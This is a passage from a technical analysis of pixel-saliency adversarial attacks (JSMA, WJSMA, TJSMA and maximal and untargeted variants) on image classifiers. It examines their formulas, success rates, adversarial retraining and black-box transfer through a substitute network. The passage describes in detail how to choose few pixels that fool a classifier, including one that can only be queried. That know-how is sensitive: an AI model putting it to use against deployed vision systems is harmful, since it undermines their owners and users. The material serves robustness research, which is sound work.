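$$\alpha^T_{pq} = (1 - x_p)\,\alpha_p + (1 - x_q)\,\alpha_q, \qquad \beta^T_{pq} = (1 - x_p)\,\beta^W_p + (1 - x_q)\,\beta^W_q$$

Each pixel's room scales its own contribution, so a good pixel can carry a partner that hardly moves. Take three candidates:

| Pixel | Value | α | Weighted β | α times distance | Weighted β times distance |
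| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| s | 0.95 | 1 | −1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| z | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The pair r and s scores $3.05 \times 2.05 = 6.25$. The pair r and z scores $3.8 \times 0.8 = 3.04$, because z also raises the rival classes. The pair s and z fails the second condition. TJSMA therefore raises r and s. Pixel r would score 6 by itself, so s adds only 0.25 to the score, but it still counts as a full changed feature.

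Choosing s is reasonable if the attack has to change two pixels, since the other possible partner, z, would reduce the benefit. Multiplying the pair's WJSMA score by both distances would do more to exclude s, but it would lead to a worse choice. The score for r and s would drop from 12 to 0.6, and the score for r and z from 2 to 1.6, so the attack would raise z instead of s. With hundreds of dark pixels to choose from, the attack will usually find a better partner than either.

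Multiplying by the distances, which are positive, cannot change whether a single feature passes the sign conditions, but it can change whether a pair does. In the 2015 example of two complementary pixels, the first has $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and the second has $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = -6$. If these betas are already weighted, WJSMA scores the pair at 26.55. But if the first pixel is at 0.95 and the second at 0, the first can add only $0.05 \times 5 = 0.25$ to the target's logit, while the second subtracts 0.5. The sum is −0.25, so TJSMA rejects the pair. The sign condition is too strict here, because the estimated fall of about 6 in the weighted sum for the other classes would far outweigh the small loss for the target.

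### Which images the factor affects

The effect of TJSMA's extra factor depends on how much the room varies among the candidate pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, TJSMA and WJSMA are the same attack, because white pixels leave the search domain at the start and all the remaining ones have a factor of 1. The factor also wouldn't matter if every pixel were the same mid-grey, because it would reduce all the scores equally.

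Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, compared the pixel values in two common test datasets. MNIST values cluster near black and white, while CIFAR-10 values spread more continuously over the range. An orange pixel in a colour photograph might have values of 0.9 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue. Each is a separate feature, and the squared factors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The red feature would need a WJSMA score 81 times that of the blue one to rank equally with it.

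In Combey and colleagues' tests, the further saving over WJSMA was larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, the opposite of what this would suggest. One possible reason is that MNIST's grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of the strokes, where the derivatives may be large, so WJSMA could often select pixels with little room to change. The networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pixel values.

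The altered datasets that Ding and colleagues built would allow a cleaner test of whether the distance factor explains TJSMA's advantage over WJSMA. They blurred MNIST digits to add grey pixels, rounded them to remove all grey, and gradually pushed CIFAR-10 values towards 0 and 1. The images remained recognisable, and networks trained in the ordinary way reached similar accuracy on all the versions. Ding and colleagues used a different kind of attack in their experiments, one that changes every pixel slightly. If the distance factor is the explanation, TJSMA's lead should grow on the blurred digits and vanish on the rounded ones.

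Combey and colleagues' plot of a 1 turning into a 5 also includes TJSMA. Its probability curves follow WJSMA's at first, then separate, and TJSMA finishes much sooner. They explain that TJSMA behaves like WJSMA until it finds "a more vulnerable component". The formula suggests a more specific reason. Most pixels around a 1 are black and have a factor of 1, so the two attacks will mostly agree until a partly lit pixel appears in one of the best pairs. Once the attacks choose different pairs, their images differ, and so do all the later derivatives. One image chosen as an illustration doesn't show how often TJSMA finishes sooner.

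### The untested maximal version

Combey and colleagues name a maximal Taylor attack, M-TJSMA, in one of their algorithm listings, but they did not test it. Their repository, *probabilistic jsma*, has maximal forms of JSMA and WJSMA but not of TJSMA. They wanted to keep the paper and the code simple, and they considered the results of the weighted maximal attack satisfactory. The maximal approach of Wiyatno and Xu compares raising and lowering pixel values at every step. WJSMA uses the same sums for both directions, while TJSMA requires two sets, one using $1 - x_i$ for raising and the other using $x_i$ for lowering.

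They call TJSMA "hardly compatible" with the maximal approach in their conclusion, which is stronger than this reason supports. Combining the two does add one complication, because a single sum no longer determines whether to raise or lower a pair of pixels. Suppose one pixel has value 0.9 with $\alpha = 3$, and another has value 0.2 with $\alpha = -1$. The plain sum is 2, so M-JSMA would consider raising both to strengthen the target. But raising them would change the target's logit by about $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, and lowering them would change it by about $-2.7 + 0.2 = -2.5$, so neither move helps. The attack would have to score the two directions separately, which roughly doubles the arithmetic for each pair but requires no extra derivatives.

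The distances may even help a maximal attack more than a one-way attack. In the earlier four-pixel example, M-JSMA selected two pixels to lower, although one was already black. With the distances included, and without class weights, lowering that pair would score $0.12^2 = 0.0144$, while raising pixels 3 and 4 would score $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. The attack would therefore raise pixels 3 and 4 and succeed in one iteration with two changed pixels, whereas M-JSMA needed two iterations and three changed pixels. A black pixel would also add nothing to a pair's score for lowering, so the attack would have less need for a separate rule to exclude black pixels.

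Césaire and colleagues later built a two-way attack with these distances, though it scores single features and so has no pair sums to reconcile. At each iteration it finds the best feature to raise, using $1 - x_i$, and the best to lower, using $x_i$, and runs its random trials on both. In untargeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks, the version that only raises features changed an average of 29.7 features on one network and 19.7 on the other, while the two-way version changed 17.0 and 11.4. The two-way version tries twice as many images per iteration, which does not explain the gain, because the one-way version still averaged 30.2 and 19.7 when the researchers doubled its number of tries.

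## Success rates and pixel counts in targeted tests

Combey and colleagues tested the targeted forms of JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with almost 795,000 attempts per attack. WJSMA and TJSMA both succeeded more often than JSMA and changed fewer features. The size of the gain depends on the network, the distortion cap and the treatment of failed attempts.

### The main results

The MNIST network was a LeNet-5 with the same layers as the one in the 2015 tests, and it classified 99.49% of the test digits correctly. The CIFAR-10 network had seven convolutional layers and correctly classified 99.96% of its training images but only 83.81% of the test images.

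The researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. These included 9,949 MNIST test images, 8,381 CIFAR-10 test images, all 60,000 MNIST training images and 9,995 of the first 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Each attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes for every image. It searched over pairs of features and raised them in full steps. Caps of 14.5% of the features on MNIST and 3.7% on CIFAR-10 limited every attempt to changing at most 112 features.

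The results on the test images were:

| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, success rate | 87.34% | 96.98% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, average L0 distance | 44.63 | 38.10 | 35.50 |
| CIFAR-10, success rate | 84.91% | 94.99% | 96.96% |
| CIFAR-10, average L0 distance | 46.13 | 38.82 | 37.45 |

Success rates on training images were similar, within 0.4 percentage points of these figures on MNIST and 0.4 to 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-10.

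On MNIST, JSMA failed in 12.66% of attempts, WJSMA in 3.02% and TJSMA in 1.32%. On CIFAR-10, the failure rates were 15.09%, 5.01% and 3.04%. WJSMA's class weighting removed about three quarters of JSMA's failures on MNIST and two thirds on CIFAR-10. TJSMA's added distance factor removed more than half of the remaining failures on MNIST and about 40% on CIFAR-10.

These figures do not show the effect of the distance factor alone, because TJSMA always includes the class weights. The researchers did not test a version that multiplies by the distance but counts all classes equally. Such a version might achieve part of the gain that appears, from the table, to come from the weights.

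TJSMA changed about a fifth fewer features than JSMA on both datasets. It changed an average of 35.5 pixels per digit, or 4.5% of the image. On CIFAR-10, it changed an average of 37.45 features, or 1.2% of the total. Each CIFAR-10 feature is one colour channel of a pixel, so 37 features could lie in anywhere from 13 to 37 pixels. Both averages are well above the minimum needed. On a small CIFAR-10 sample, Carlini and Wagner's much slower L0 attack changed only 25 features on average.

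Changing fewer features does not necessarily make the change less visible, since TJSMA favours dark pixels. Combey and colleagues write that images from WJSMA and TJSMA look less noisy "at first glance" than those from JSMA. They illustrate this with one handwritten 0 and one photograph of a car, but they do not report L2 distances or a test with human viewers for the targeted attacks.

### Comparisons on the same image

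An average can hide how often one attack does better than another, so the researchers also compared the number of iterations each attack took on the same image with the same target. TJSMA was the fastest most often, followed by WJSMA. In pairwise comparisons, each variant beat JSMA more often than it lost, and TJSMA did the same against WJSMA.

Although TJSMA has the advantage overall, WJSMA needed fewer iterations for a large share of the images. This is unsurprising because, in a greedy search, a pair of pixels that looks better early on can make the target class harder to reach later.

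The three-way comparison slightly overstates JSMA's share of the wins because it leaves out attempts in which WJSMA and TJSMA took the same number of iterations and both beat JSMA.

The variants tend to beat JSMA more often than they lose to it, and by larger margins. On MNIST, JSMA changed over 17 more features than the variant on average when it lost, while the variant changed fewer than 10 more when JSMA won. Combey and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-10.

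### Why the averages understate the gain

The average L0 distances cover only successful attempts, which puts the more successful attack at a disadvantage. Suppose two attacks would need the following numbers of features on three images, with a cap of 112:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Successes | Average over successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack A | 20 | 40 | 130 | 2 of 3 | 30 |
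| Attack B | 18 | 36 | 96 | 3 of 3 | 50 |

Attack B needs fewer features than Attack A on every image, but its average is much higher. Attack A fails on the third image, so its average excludes the 130 features it would need there.

In the published results, the variants have both the higher success rates and the lower averages, so this effect cannot explain their lead. It makes the lead look smaller than it is. A simple correction is to count each failed attempt as 112 features, the most that the attack could change before giving up:

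| | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, successes only | 44.6 | 38.1 | 35.5 |
| MNIST, failures counted as 112 | 53.2 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, successes only | 46.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10, failures counted as 112 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 39.7 |

After the correction, TJSMA changes about 17 fewer features than JSMA on MNIST, up from about 9, and about 16 fewer on CIFAR-10, also up from about 9. WJSMA's advantage over JSMA also nearly doubles on both datasets. The corrected figures probably still understate JSMA's disadvantage, because an attempt that failed at 112 features would have needed more to succeed, and JSMA had the most failures.

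The corrected averages also give a rough idea of how often WJSMA beat JSMA. Over all MNIST attempts, WJSMA changed about 13 fewer features on average than JSMA. If its wins were by an average of not much more than 17 features, with failures again counted as 112, it must have won in at least 70% of attempts.

### The cap and the choice of network

The success rates depend on the iteration cap. An attempt that would reach the target in its 57th iteration counts as a failure, just like one that would never reach it. All three attacks would fail on most images with a very low cap and would probably succeed on most with a very high one. The gap of about ten percentage points between JSMA and WJSMA is therefore specific to this cap.

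Two other experiments show how much a limit on changes can matter. Carlini and Wagner's logit version of JSMA, run without a cap, had to change 180 features on average for the hardest target digit, more than the 112 allowed here. Combey and colleagues ran an untargeted test on a network that imitated a traffic-sign classifier. The weights raised the logit version's success rate by 9.5 points when the attack changed 1% of the features and by 2.7 points when it changed 5%.

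The cap also affects the average L0 distance. Raising the cap adds successes that need many changes, which increases the average even though the attack is the same. Comparing an average from a capped test with one from an uncapped test is therefore misleading.

Allowing the same number of iterations on both datasets makes the tests easier to compare, but not equally strict. At the 14.5% used for MNIST, an attack on CIFAR-10 would have had 222 iterations and could have changed 444 features. Some of the failed attacks in the table would presumably have succeeded.

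The results depend on the network at least as much as on the cap. Against a second, slightly less accurate LeNet-5, JSMA succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test images, while WJSMA and TJSMA both exceeded 99.5%. Their lead over JSMA was about 3 points, compared with 9.6 and 11.3 points on the main network.

The new maps removed a similar share of JSMA's failures on both networks, although the gap in points was smaller on the second. JSMA failed in only 3.3% of attempts there, so no variant could have gained more than 3.3 points. The variants failed in less than 0.5% of attempts, which removed at least 85% of JSMA's failures. On the main network, WJSMA removed 76% and TJSMA removed 90%.

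The researchers say they preferred the more accurate network partly because it gave their attacks a larger advantage over JSMA, and partly to keep the paper short. The gain of about ten points overstates what the variants add on a network that JSMA already fools almost every time.

JSMA's success rate differed by 9.4 percentage points between the two LeNet-5 networks, almost as much as the 9.6 points that the class weights added on the main network. Each rate is precise for its network because the tests used many images, but the rates give little information about how much results would vary across networks. Testing several separately trained networks per dataset would give a better estimate of the typical gain.

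### Which version of JSMA the variants beat

The baseline was the CleverHans version of JSMA, which uses the same loop and search domain as the variants. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the variants' gain over it may depend on whether the baseline takes derivatives of logits or of probabilities.

The later code in CleverHans differentiates the network's logits. An older release offers two implementations of the attack, one of which differentiates the probabilities, so the version matters. The evidence suggests that Combey and colleagues used logits, since they define JSMA with logits in the paper and describe running each batch until the attack has finished on every image, as the later code does.

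If the baseline used logits, no targeted test compares WJSMA with the probability version of JSMA. This is the most important gap in the evidence for WJSMA, because the derivatives of the probabilities already contain the class weights. An attacker might get much of the improvement by switching from logits to probabilities, as happened in the untargeted test on the imitation network.

For targeted attacks, the best available guide is Carlini and Wagner's earlier comparison. With a random target on MNIST, their probability version changed 20% fewer features than their logit version. WJSMA changed 24% fewer than JSMA, with each failure counted as 112 changed features. These reductions are close enough that WJSMA might have little or no advantage over the probability version on digits.

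The result may be different on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner's probability version needed nearly twice as many features as the logit version for a random target, while WJSMA again needed 24% fewer than JSMA. If the same pattern held on Combey and colleagues' network, WJSMA would clearly beat the probability version. The two studies used different networks and treated failures differently, so only a direct test could show whether it does.

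The training code in *probabilistic jsma* uses label smoothing by default, so vanishing derivatives, the usual reason to avoid probabilities, may not have been a problem here. Testing the probability version on the published networks would have been informative.

### Retraining on altered images

Combey and colleagues also tested whether training on altered images could make a network harder to attack. For each of the three attacks, they added 20,000 altered digits from successful attempts, 2,000 per class, to the 60,000 ordinary training images and trained a new network on the combined set. They then ran all three attacks on each new network, again with nine targets per image.

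The table shows the success rates on test images, with the average L0 distance over successes in brackets. The first row repeats the results for the original network.

| Images added to the training data | JSMA | WJSMA | TJSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.34% (44.63) | 96.98% (38.10) | 98.68% (35.50) |
| From JSMA | 77.94% (54.48) | 84.79% (52.66) | 85.08% (52.83) |
| From WJSMA | 77.61% (56.29) | 90.05% (52.72) | 92.01% (52.18) |
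| From TJSMA | 76.42% (54.26) | 86.18% (54.20) | 87.36% (54.49) |

All nine success rates fell, by 6.7 to 13.6 percentage points, and all nine average distances rose. The paper reports that success rates fell by about 8 points and iterations rose by about 26%, but the averages over the nine cells are larger, at about 10 points and 38%. The defence was still weak, because every attack succeeded in more than three quarters of attempts on every retrained network.

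WJSMA and TJSMA had their lowest success rates against the network trained on JSMA images. JSMA had its lowest success rate against the network trained on TJSMA images, but by only 1.5 points. These results do not fit the journal version's statement that networks trained against WJSMA and TJSMA perform best for the defender. The next sentence of that version says that the JSMA-trained network gives the lowest success rates. Another version of the paper names JSMA and TJSMA as the best sources of training images, which agrees better with the table.

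The table contradicts a different claim in that version's introduction, that training on WJSMA or TJSMA images makes a network more robust against JSMA, while training on JSMA images has less effect on the two variants. Training on JSMA images lowered WJSMA's success rate by 12.2 points and TJSMA's by 13.6. Training on WJSMA images lowered JSMA's success rate by 9.7 points, and TJSMA images lowered it by 10.9.

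The L0 distances again need to be corrected for failed attacks. On the network trained with TJSMA images, all three attacks change between 54.2 and 54.5 features on average when they succeed, but JSMA failed in almost a quarter of attempts. Counting each failure as 112 features raises the averages to 67.9 for JSMA, 62.2 for WJSMA and 61.8 for TJSMA, so the variants' averages are about six features lower than JSMA's.

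On the network trained with JSMA images, the corrected averages are 67.2, 61.7 and 61.7, almost the same as on the TJSMA-trained network. The two networks are therefore about equally resistant by this measure, which combines successes and distances. The network trained with WJSMA images is clearly weaker against the variants, with corrected averages of 58.6 for WJSMA and 57.0 for TJSMA.

Oddly, WJSMA images gave the weakest protection against WJSMA. None of the three attacks had its lowest success rate after training on its own images. JSMA images may have protected well because JSMA changes more features, so its successful images may expose the network to more extensive damage. The researchers could have tested this by choosing images with the same number of changed features from each attack.

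Chance differences between networks could also explain the ranking. There was only one network for each source of images, and the two LeNet-5 networks trained without altered images already differed by 9.4 points in JSMA's success rate. The differences between the retrained networks are smaller, at no more than 7 points for any attack. (One reported number also looks wrong. The paper counts 9,991 correctly classified test images for the TJSMA-trained network, which would mean 99.91% accuracy, but it gives the accuracy of all three as roughly 99.3%.)

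The general improvement is more convincing than the ranking because it appears in all nine comparisons. The retrained networks were also slightly less accurate than the original, and the other less accurate network was easier to attack. But the test had no control group. Adding 20,000 digits with random white speckles to the training set would have shown how much of the improvement came from the attacks' choice of pixels and how much from training on noisy images.

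The researchers also produced the altered training images only once and did not replace them as the new networks learned. They then ran the attacks again on the finished networks, so the test measures resistance to new attacks. They did not test how much a network would gain from training that keeps producing new altered images against its current weights. Such training would repeatedly expose the network to changes in the pixels where it was still vulnerable, and could change how JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA rank as sources of training images.

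## Weighted maps without a target class

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can also use class weights and distances. Combey and colleagues added both to the untargeted attack NT-JSMA and to the maximal attack M-JSMA. They left the maximal Taylor attack out of their main tests, which used photographs of traffic signs.

### The untargeted maps

NT-JSMA looks for pairs of features that lower the true class $y$ and raise the total for all the other classes. The weighted version, NT-WJSMA, leaves the first quantity alone and weights the second:

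$$\alpha_{pq} = \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial x_q}, \qquad \beta^W_{pq} = \sum_{k \neq y} F_k \left( \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_p} + \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_q} \right)$$

When the attack raises features, the score is $-\alpha_{pq}\,\beta^W_{pq}$ if $\alpha_{pq} < 0$ and $\beta^W_{pq} > 0$, and 0 otherwise. The Taylor version, NT-TJSMA, multiplies the derivatives for features $p$ and $q$ by $1 - x_p$ and $1 - x_q$, respectively, before adding them. Both attacks also have a probability version that uses the derivatives of $F$ instead of $Z$ and keeps the weights.

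The targeted derivation also justifies the logit version, with $y$ in place of $t$ and both signs reversed. A negative $\alpha$ and a positive $\beta^W$ each lower the true class's probability.

The weights have a different job here. In a targeted attack the true class is part of the weighted sum, and at the start it has nearly all the weight. The untargeted sum leaves it out, so the weights only decide which of the rivals matter. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.90, rival A has 0.08, rival B has 0.001, and the other classes share the rest. Two pairs of black pixels change the logits at these rates:

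| | True class | A | B | NT-JSMA score (logits) | NT-WJSMA score (logits) | True class's probability after a full step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Pair 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.004 | 0.68 |

NT-JSMA picks pair 2 because it raises the other classes by more in total. But B starts so far behind that the classifier's answer stays the same. NT-WJSMA picks pair 1, which puts A in the lead at once. (The last column assumes constant rates of change.)

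As in the targeted attack, the weights make no difference when all the classes in the sum are equally probable. Label smoothing, the default in *probabilistic jsma*, trains the network to give the wrong classes equal probabilities. So the weights can help only to the extent that the network's outputs differ from its training labels, or once the attack has made some wrong classes more probable than others.

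### The maximal weighted attack

M-WJSMA computes two weighted maps for each class, one for raising feature values and one for lowering them. The traffic-sign data has 43 classes (42 possible targets and the true class), so each iteration computes 86 maps. The attack selects the pair of features with the best score on any map, sets both to 1 if that map is for raising or 0 if it is for lowering, and removes them from the search domain. It stops when the classifier no longer predicts $y$.

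The printed listings of the untargeted and maximal attacks contain a mistake in this stopping rule. The loop continues while the predicted class differs from $t$, a condition copied from the targeted attack. In these listings $t$ is the true class, so a program that followed them literally would stop before changing anything.

The starting domain matters more. Wiyatno and Xu start M-JSMA with all the features, but the listing for M-WJSMA leaves out every feature that starts at 0 or 1, so the attack can never change a pixel that was black or white in the original image.

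On an MNIST digit, this rule would exclude the whole black background, roughly four fifths of the image, from the attack. The attack could erase strokes or brighten their grey edges, but it could not draw a new stroke. It would probably behave much like an attack that only lowers pixel values. In the capped 2015 tests on digits, lowering pixel values had a far lower success rate than raising them.

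The documentation in *probabilistic jsma* does not make clear whether the program follows the printed rule. It lists the two maximal attacks, `mjsma` and `mwjsma`, and the settings for the lowest and highest feature values, but it does not describe the starting domain. Combey and colleagues ran M-WJSMA only on traffic signs. Colour photographs usually contain few values at exactly 0 or 1, so the rule would have made little difference there, and the results below may not carry over to digits.

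### Results with full access to the network

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 features, as in CIFAR-10. The network was a small one similar to AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, and it classified 95.83% of the test images correctly. Combey and colleagues used the first 1,000 test images and a distortion cap of 3.7%, which again allows 112 features to be changed.

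The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 960. The researchers therefore seem to have counted only the 960 images that the network classified correctly, which would fit its accuracy. The failure counts in the table are based on this assumption, and the last column counts each failure as 112 changed features.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean L0 distance, successes only | Failures | Mean L0 distance, failures as 112 |
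| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NT-JSMA | 91.35% | 20.66 | 83 | 28.6 |
| NT-WJSMA | 95.31% | 17.63 | 45 | 22.1 |
| NT-TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.86 | 30 | 18.9 |
| M-JSMA | 98.44% | 18.99 | 15 | 20.4 |
| M-WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.52 | 6 | 16.1 |

Adding weights removed almost half of NT-JSMA's failures, and adding the distance factor removed a third of the rest. Searching over all classes and both directions improved the success rate more than either change. M-JSMA, which does this search without weights or distances, failed on only 15 images. On successful images, however, NT-TJSMA changed about three fewer features than M-JSMA.

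M-WJSMA is best on both measures. In the published averages, which exclude failures, it changes 0.34 fewer features than NT-TJSMA. Including failures widens the gap to 2.7 features because NT-TJSMA has 24 more of them. M-WJSMA's advantage over M-JSMA in success rate is less certain because it is a difference of nine images on one network.

The cap on the number of changes explains NT-TJSMA's remaining failures. In a separate test without the cap, the attack succeeded on every image from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

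Combey and colleagues do not say whether the attacks in this table used logits or probabilities. They may have used logits, since an example command in the repository that leaves the switch unset saves its output in a folder marked "z". If so, the comparison has the same gap as the targeted one, because the weighted attacks were never compared with the unweighted probability version on this network. The transfer test did compare the two.

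### Images made on a substitute network

In the transfer test, the attacker can't see inside the traffic-sign network, which returns one class label per image. The attacker also wants to send it as few images as possible. Combey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute using Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. This method trains the substitute on images labelled by the real network, uses the substitute's derivatives to make slightly shifted copies, gets the real network's labels for those copies, and trains the substitute again. The example in *probabilistic jsma* does this for six rounds. The substitute had three convolutional layers and no hidden dense layers, while the real network had two convolutional layers and two hidden dense layers.

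The researchers then attacked the substitute with full access and tested the altered images on the real network. Each attack had to use its whole budget, even if it fooled the substitute early, because an image that only just fools the substitute often fails to fool the real one. The budgets ran from 1% to 5% of the features, or 30 to 152 features when rounded down to whole pairs. Each cell in this table gives the percentage success rate on the substitute, then, after the slash, on the real network.

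| Attack | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NT-JSMA, logits | 65.9 / 43.0 | 81.2 / 56.6 | 88.5 / 65.1 | 92.9 / 69.2 | 96.0 / 71.9 |
| NT-WJSMA, logits | 75.4 / 46.5 | 89.4 / 59.2 | 95.5 / 67.2 | 97.1 / 71.0 | 98.7 / 73.6 |
| NT-TJSMA, logits | 78.6 / 48.2 | 93.1 / 63.4 | 97.7 / 70.2 | 99.2 / 75.3 | 99.9 / 77.9 |
| M-JSMA, logits | 37.0 / 31.8 | 55.4 / 50.1 | 68.9 / 58.8 | 77.7 / 68.5 | 83.5 / 72.7 |
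| M-WJSMA, logits | 40.7 / 34.2 | 56.8 / 49.5 | 67.4 / 59.2 | 74.7 / 65.1 | 79.5 / 68.4 |
| NT-JSMA, probabilities | 75.3 / 48.1 | 88.6 / 62.1 | 94.4 / 69.3 | 97.4 / 73.9 | 98.5 / 76.3 |
| NT-WJSMA, probabilities | 77.1 / 44.8 | 91.3 / 58.0 | 95.8 / 64.1 | 98.3 / 67.5 | 99.0 / 71.1 |
| NT-TJSMA, probabilities | 80.1 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 64.1 | 98.6 / 70.7 | 99.5 / 74.8 | 100 / 77.2 |
| M-JSMA, probabilities | 77.0 / 45.4 | 94.9 / 56.5 | 99.0 / 64.5 | 100 / 69.9 | 100 / 72.3 |
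| M-WJSMA, probabilities | 77.4 / 43.4 | 95.3 / 58.8 | 99.2 / 65.3 | 100 / 69.5 | 100 / 72.1 |

NT-TJSMA fooled the real network most often at every budget. Its probability version did best at budgets up to 3%, and its logit version did best at 4% and 5%. Combey and colleagues recommend the probability version for this use. However, it beat plain NT-JSMA with probabilities by only 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points, and some of that lead may come from altering the image more. All the attacks change the same number of features here, but the distance factor favours features that can still change by a large amount.

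A high success rate on the substitute did not guarantee a high one on the real network. At a 5% budget, M-JSMA fooled the substitute on every image when it used probabilities and on only 83.5% when it used logits, but the real network misclassified about 72% in both cases. This suggests that at the larger budgets, many of the real network's errors don't depend on choosing the right pixels for the substitute. The researchers did not test the same number of randomly chosen pixels, which would have shown how many of the errors this applies to. They also don't report either network's error rate on the unaltered images in this test.

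### Why weighting probabilities counts them twice

At a budget of 1%, the weights raised NT-JSMA's success on the substitute by 9.5 points with logits but by only 1.8 with probabilities. On the real network they added 3.5 points with logits and took away 3.3 with probabilities. The loss appears at every budget and reaches 6.4 points at 4%. (The five budgets are not independent tests, because a larger one continues the same sequence of changes.)

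The derivative of $F_k$ already contains $F_k$ as a factor, so multiplying by $F_k$ again gives $F_k^2$. If one rival has a probability of 0.08 and another has 0.01, the logit version of NT-WJSMA gives the first 8 times the weight of the second, while the probability version gives it 64 times the weight.

The extra factor also changes what the attack aims for. By the ordinary rule for differentiating a square,

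$$\beta^W_i = \sum_{k \neq y} F_k\, \frac{\partial F_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{2}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_{k \neq y} F_k^2$$

A sum of squared probabilities is largest when one class has all the probability. The attack therefore looks for features that lower the true class's probability and concentrate the lost probability in one other class. Without weights, $\beta$ equals $-\alpha$, so it makes no difference which other class gains. The weighted $\beta^W$ does not equal $-\alpha$, so the second sign condition can reject a pair that would lower the true class's probability, and ranking features individually no longer finds the best pair.

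Concentrating the probability in one rival can help. In the earlier example, plain NT-JSMA rejected a pair that raised the strongest rival by 0.12 and chose one that raised each of nine rivals by 0.02. If the strongest rival has a probability of 0.30 and the other eight share 0.10, the weighted scores are 0.0043 for the rejected pair and 0.0014 for the chosen one, so NT-WJSMA picks the better pair. That would explain its small gain on the substitute.

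The same preference may explain the loss on the real network. The strongest rival class on the substitute need not be the strongest on the network it imitates, so pixels that push towards that class may have little effect there. Pixels that weaken the true class have a better chance of working on both. Results for the maximal attacks, which can also follow a single rival's map, give this some support. When using probabilities, these attacks fooled the substitute more often than NT-JSMA at every budget, but fooled the real network less often.

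The probability version of NT-TJSMA contains the same double weights and still transfers best, so the distance factor must more than compensate for them. Keeping the distances without the weights might transfer even better, but Combey and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Why the maximal attacks do badly with logits

At a 1% budget on the substitute, M-JSMA succeeded on 77% of images with probabilities but only 37% with logits. NT-JSMA reached 65.9% with logits, so M-JSMA's extra options made the attack much worse. Combey and colleagues note the poor results but don't explain them. The starting domain is unlikely to be the cause, because the same attacks do well with probabilities.

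One possible explanation, inferred here and not tested in the paper, is that logit changes are not comparable across classes. A maximal attack takes the highest score on any class's map. With probabilities, a very unlikely class can hardly ever have the highest score, because its derivatives are tiny. With logits, its derivatives can be as large as any other class's, and the score ignores how far its logit is below the top class's. With 43 classes, one of the very unlikely ones will often have the largest derivatives, and it may be a different one at the next iteration.

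The weights don't cure this. M-WJSMA weights the classes that a map tries to lower, but not the class it tries to raise. The two pairs from the first example show the difference:

| | M-JSMA, logits | M-WJSMA, logits | M-JSMA, probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 (raises A, at 0.08) | 3 | 2.7 | 0.094 |
| Pair 2 (raises B, at 0.001) | 4 | 3.6 | 0.009 |

Both logit versions choose pair 2, which leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. NT-WJSMA avoided that mistake because its weighted sum included B. M-WJSMA selects the map with B as its target, where B's slope counts in full and the true class has a weight of 0.90 for both pairs.

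The weights do fix another fault of unweighted logits, which is that adding the same amount to every logit changes the scores but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A pair that raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other 42 by 1 each would score 4.2 in M-JSMA, more than either pair in the table, although it brings that class only 1.1 closer to the true class and brings no other class closer. In M-WJSMA it would score at most 0.1. This may be why the weights help M-JSMA a little at the smallest budgets.

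At 3% and above, however, the weights lower its success on the substitute, by 4 points at a 5% budget. This may be because every attack must use its whole budget. Before the substitute makes a mistake, the true class has most of the weight, so M-WJSMA lowers that class's score. Once another class, A, has the highest score, A has most of the weight, and the attack may start to lower A's score in favour of a third class. The true class can then become the top prediction again.

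For example, suppose the attack has brought A's probability to 0.70, with the true class at 0.25 and B at 0.05. Raising a certain pair of black pixels would change A's logit by −5, the true class's by 1 and B's by 2. M-WJSMA's best map for this pair is B's, with a score of 6.5, so it would raise the pair, and the true class would return to the lead with a probability of about 0.65. M-JSMA would instead lower the pair to strengthen A, whether it used logits or probabilities. These pixels are black and can't go lower, so the image would stay misclassified. The untargeted attacks avoid the problem because their only map is the one that lowers the true class.

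Results on networks with fewer classes fit the first explanation. On ten-class data, Wiyatno and Xu's M-JSMA changed 15.3 features with logits and 14.1 with probabilities on MNIST, 22.0 and 18.8 on Fashion-MNIST, and 25.7 and 19.1 on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on at least 99.9% of images either way. Logits were worse on all three datasets, but did much better than on the substitute, where changing 30 features was enough for only 37% of images. The ten-class attacks also stopped at the first wrong answer and had no cap, so the number of classes is not the only difference.

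The test with full access to the traffic-sign network also stopped at the first wrong answer, and the maximal attacks had the highest success rates of the five. If the maximal attacks used logits in that test, 43 classes cannot be enough to make a maximal attack fail, and much of the failure on the substitute must come from the substitute or from being forced to use the whole perturbation budget. If they used probabilities, the result is not evidence about logits. Rerunning the logit versions on the substitute with the ordinary stopping rule would separate the two explanations.

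## Running time and larger images

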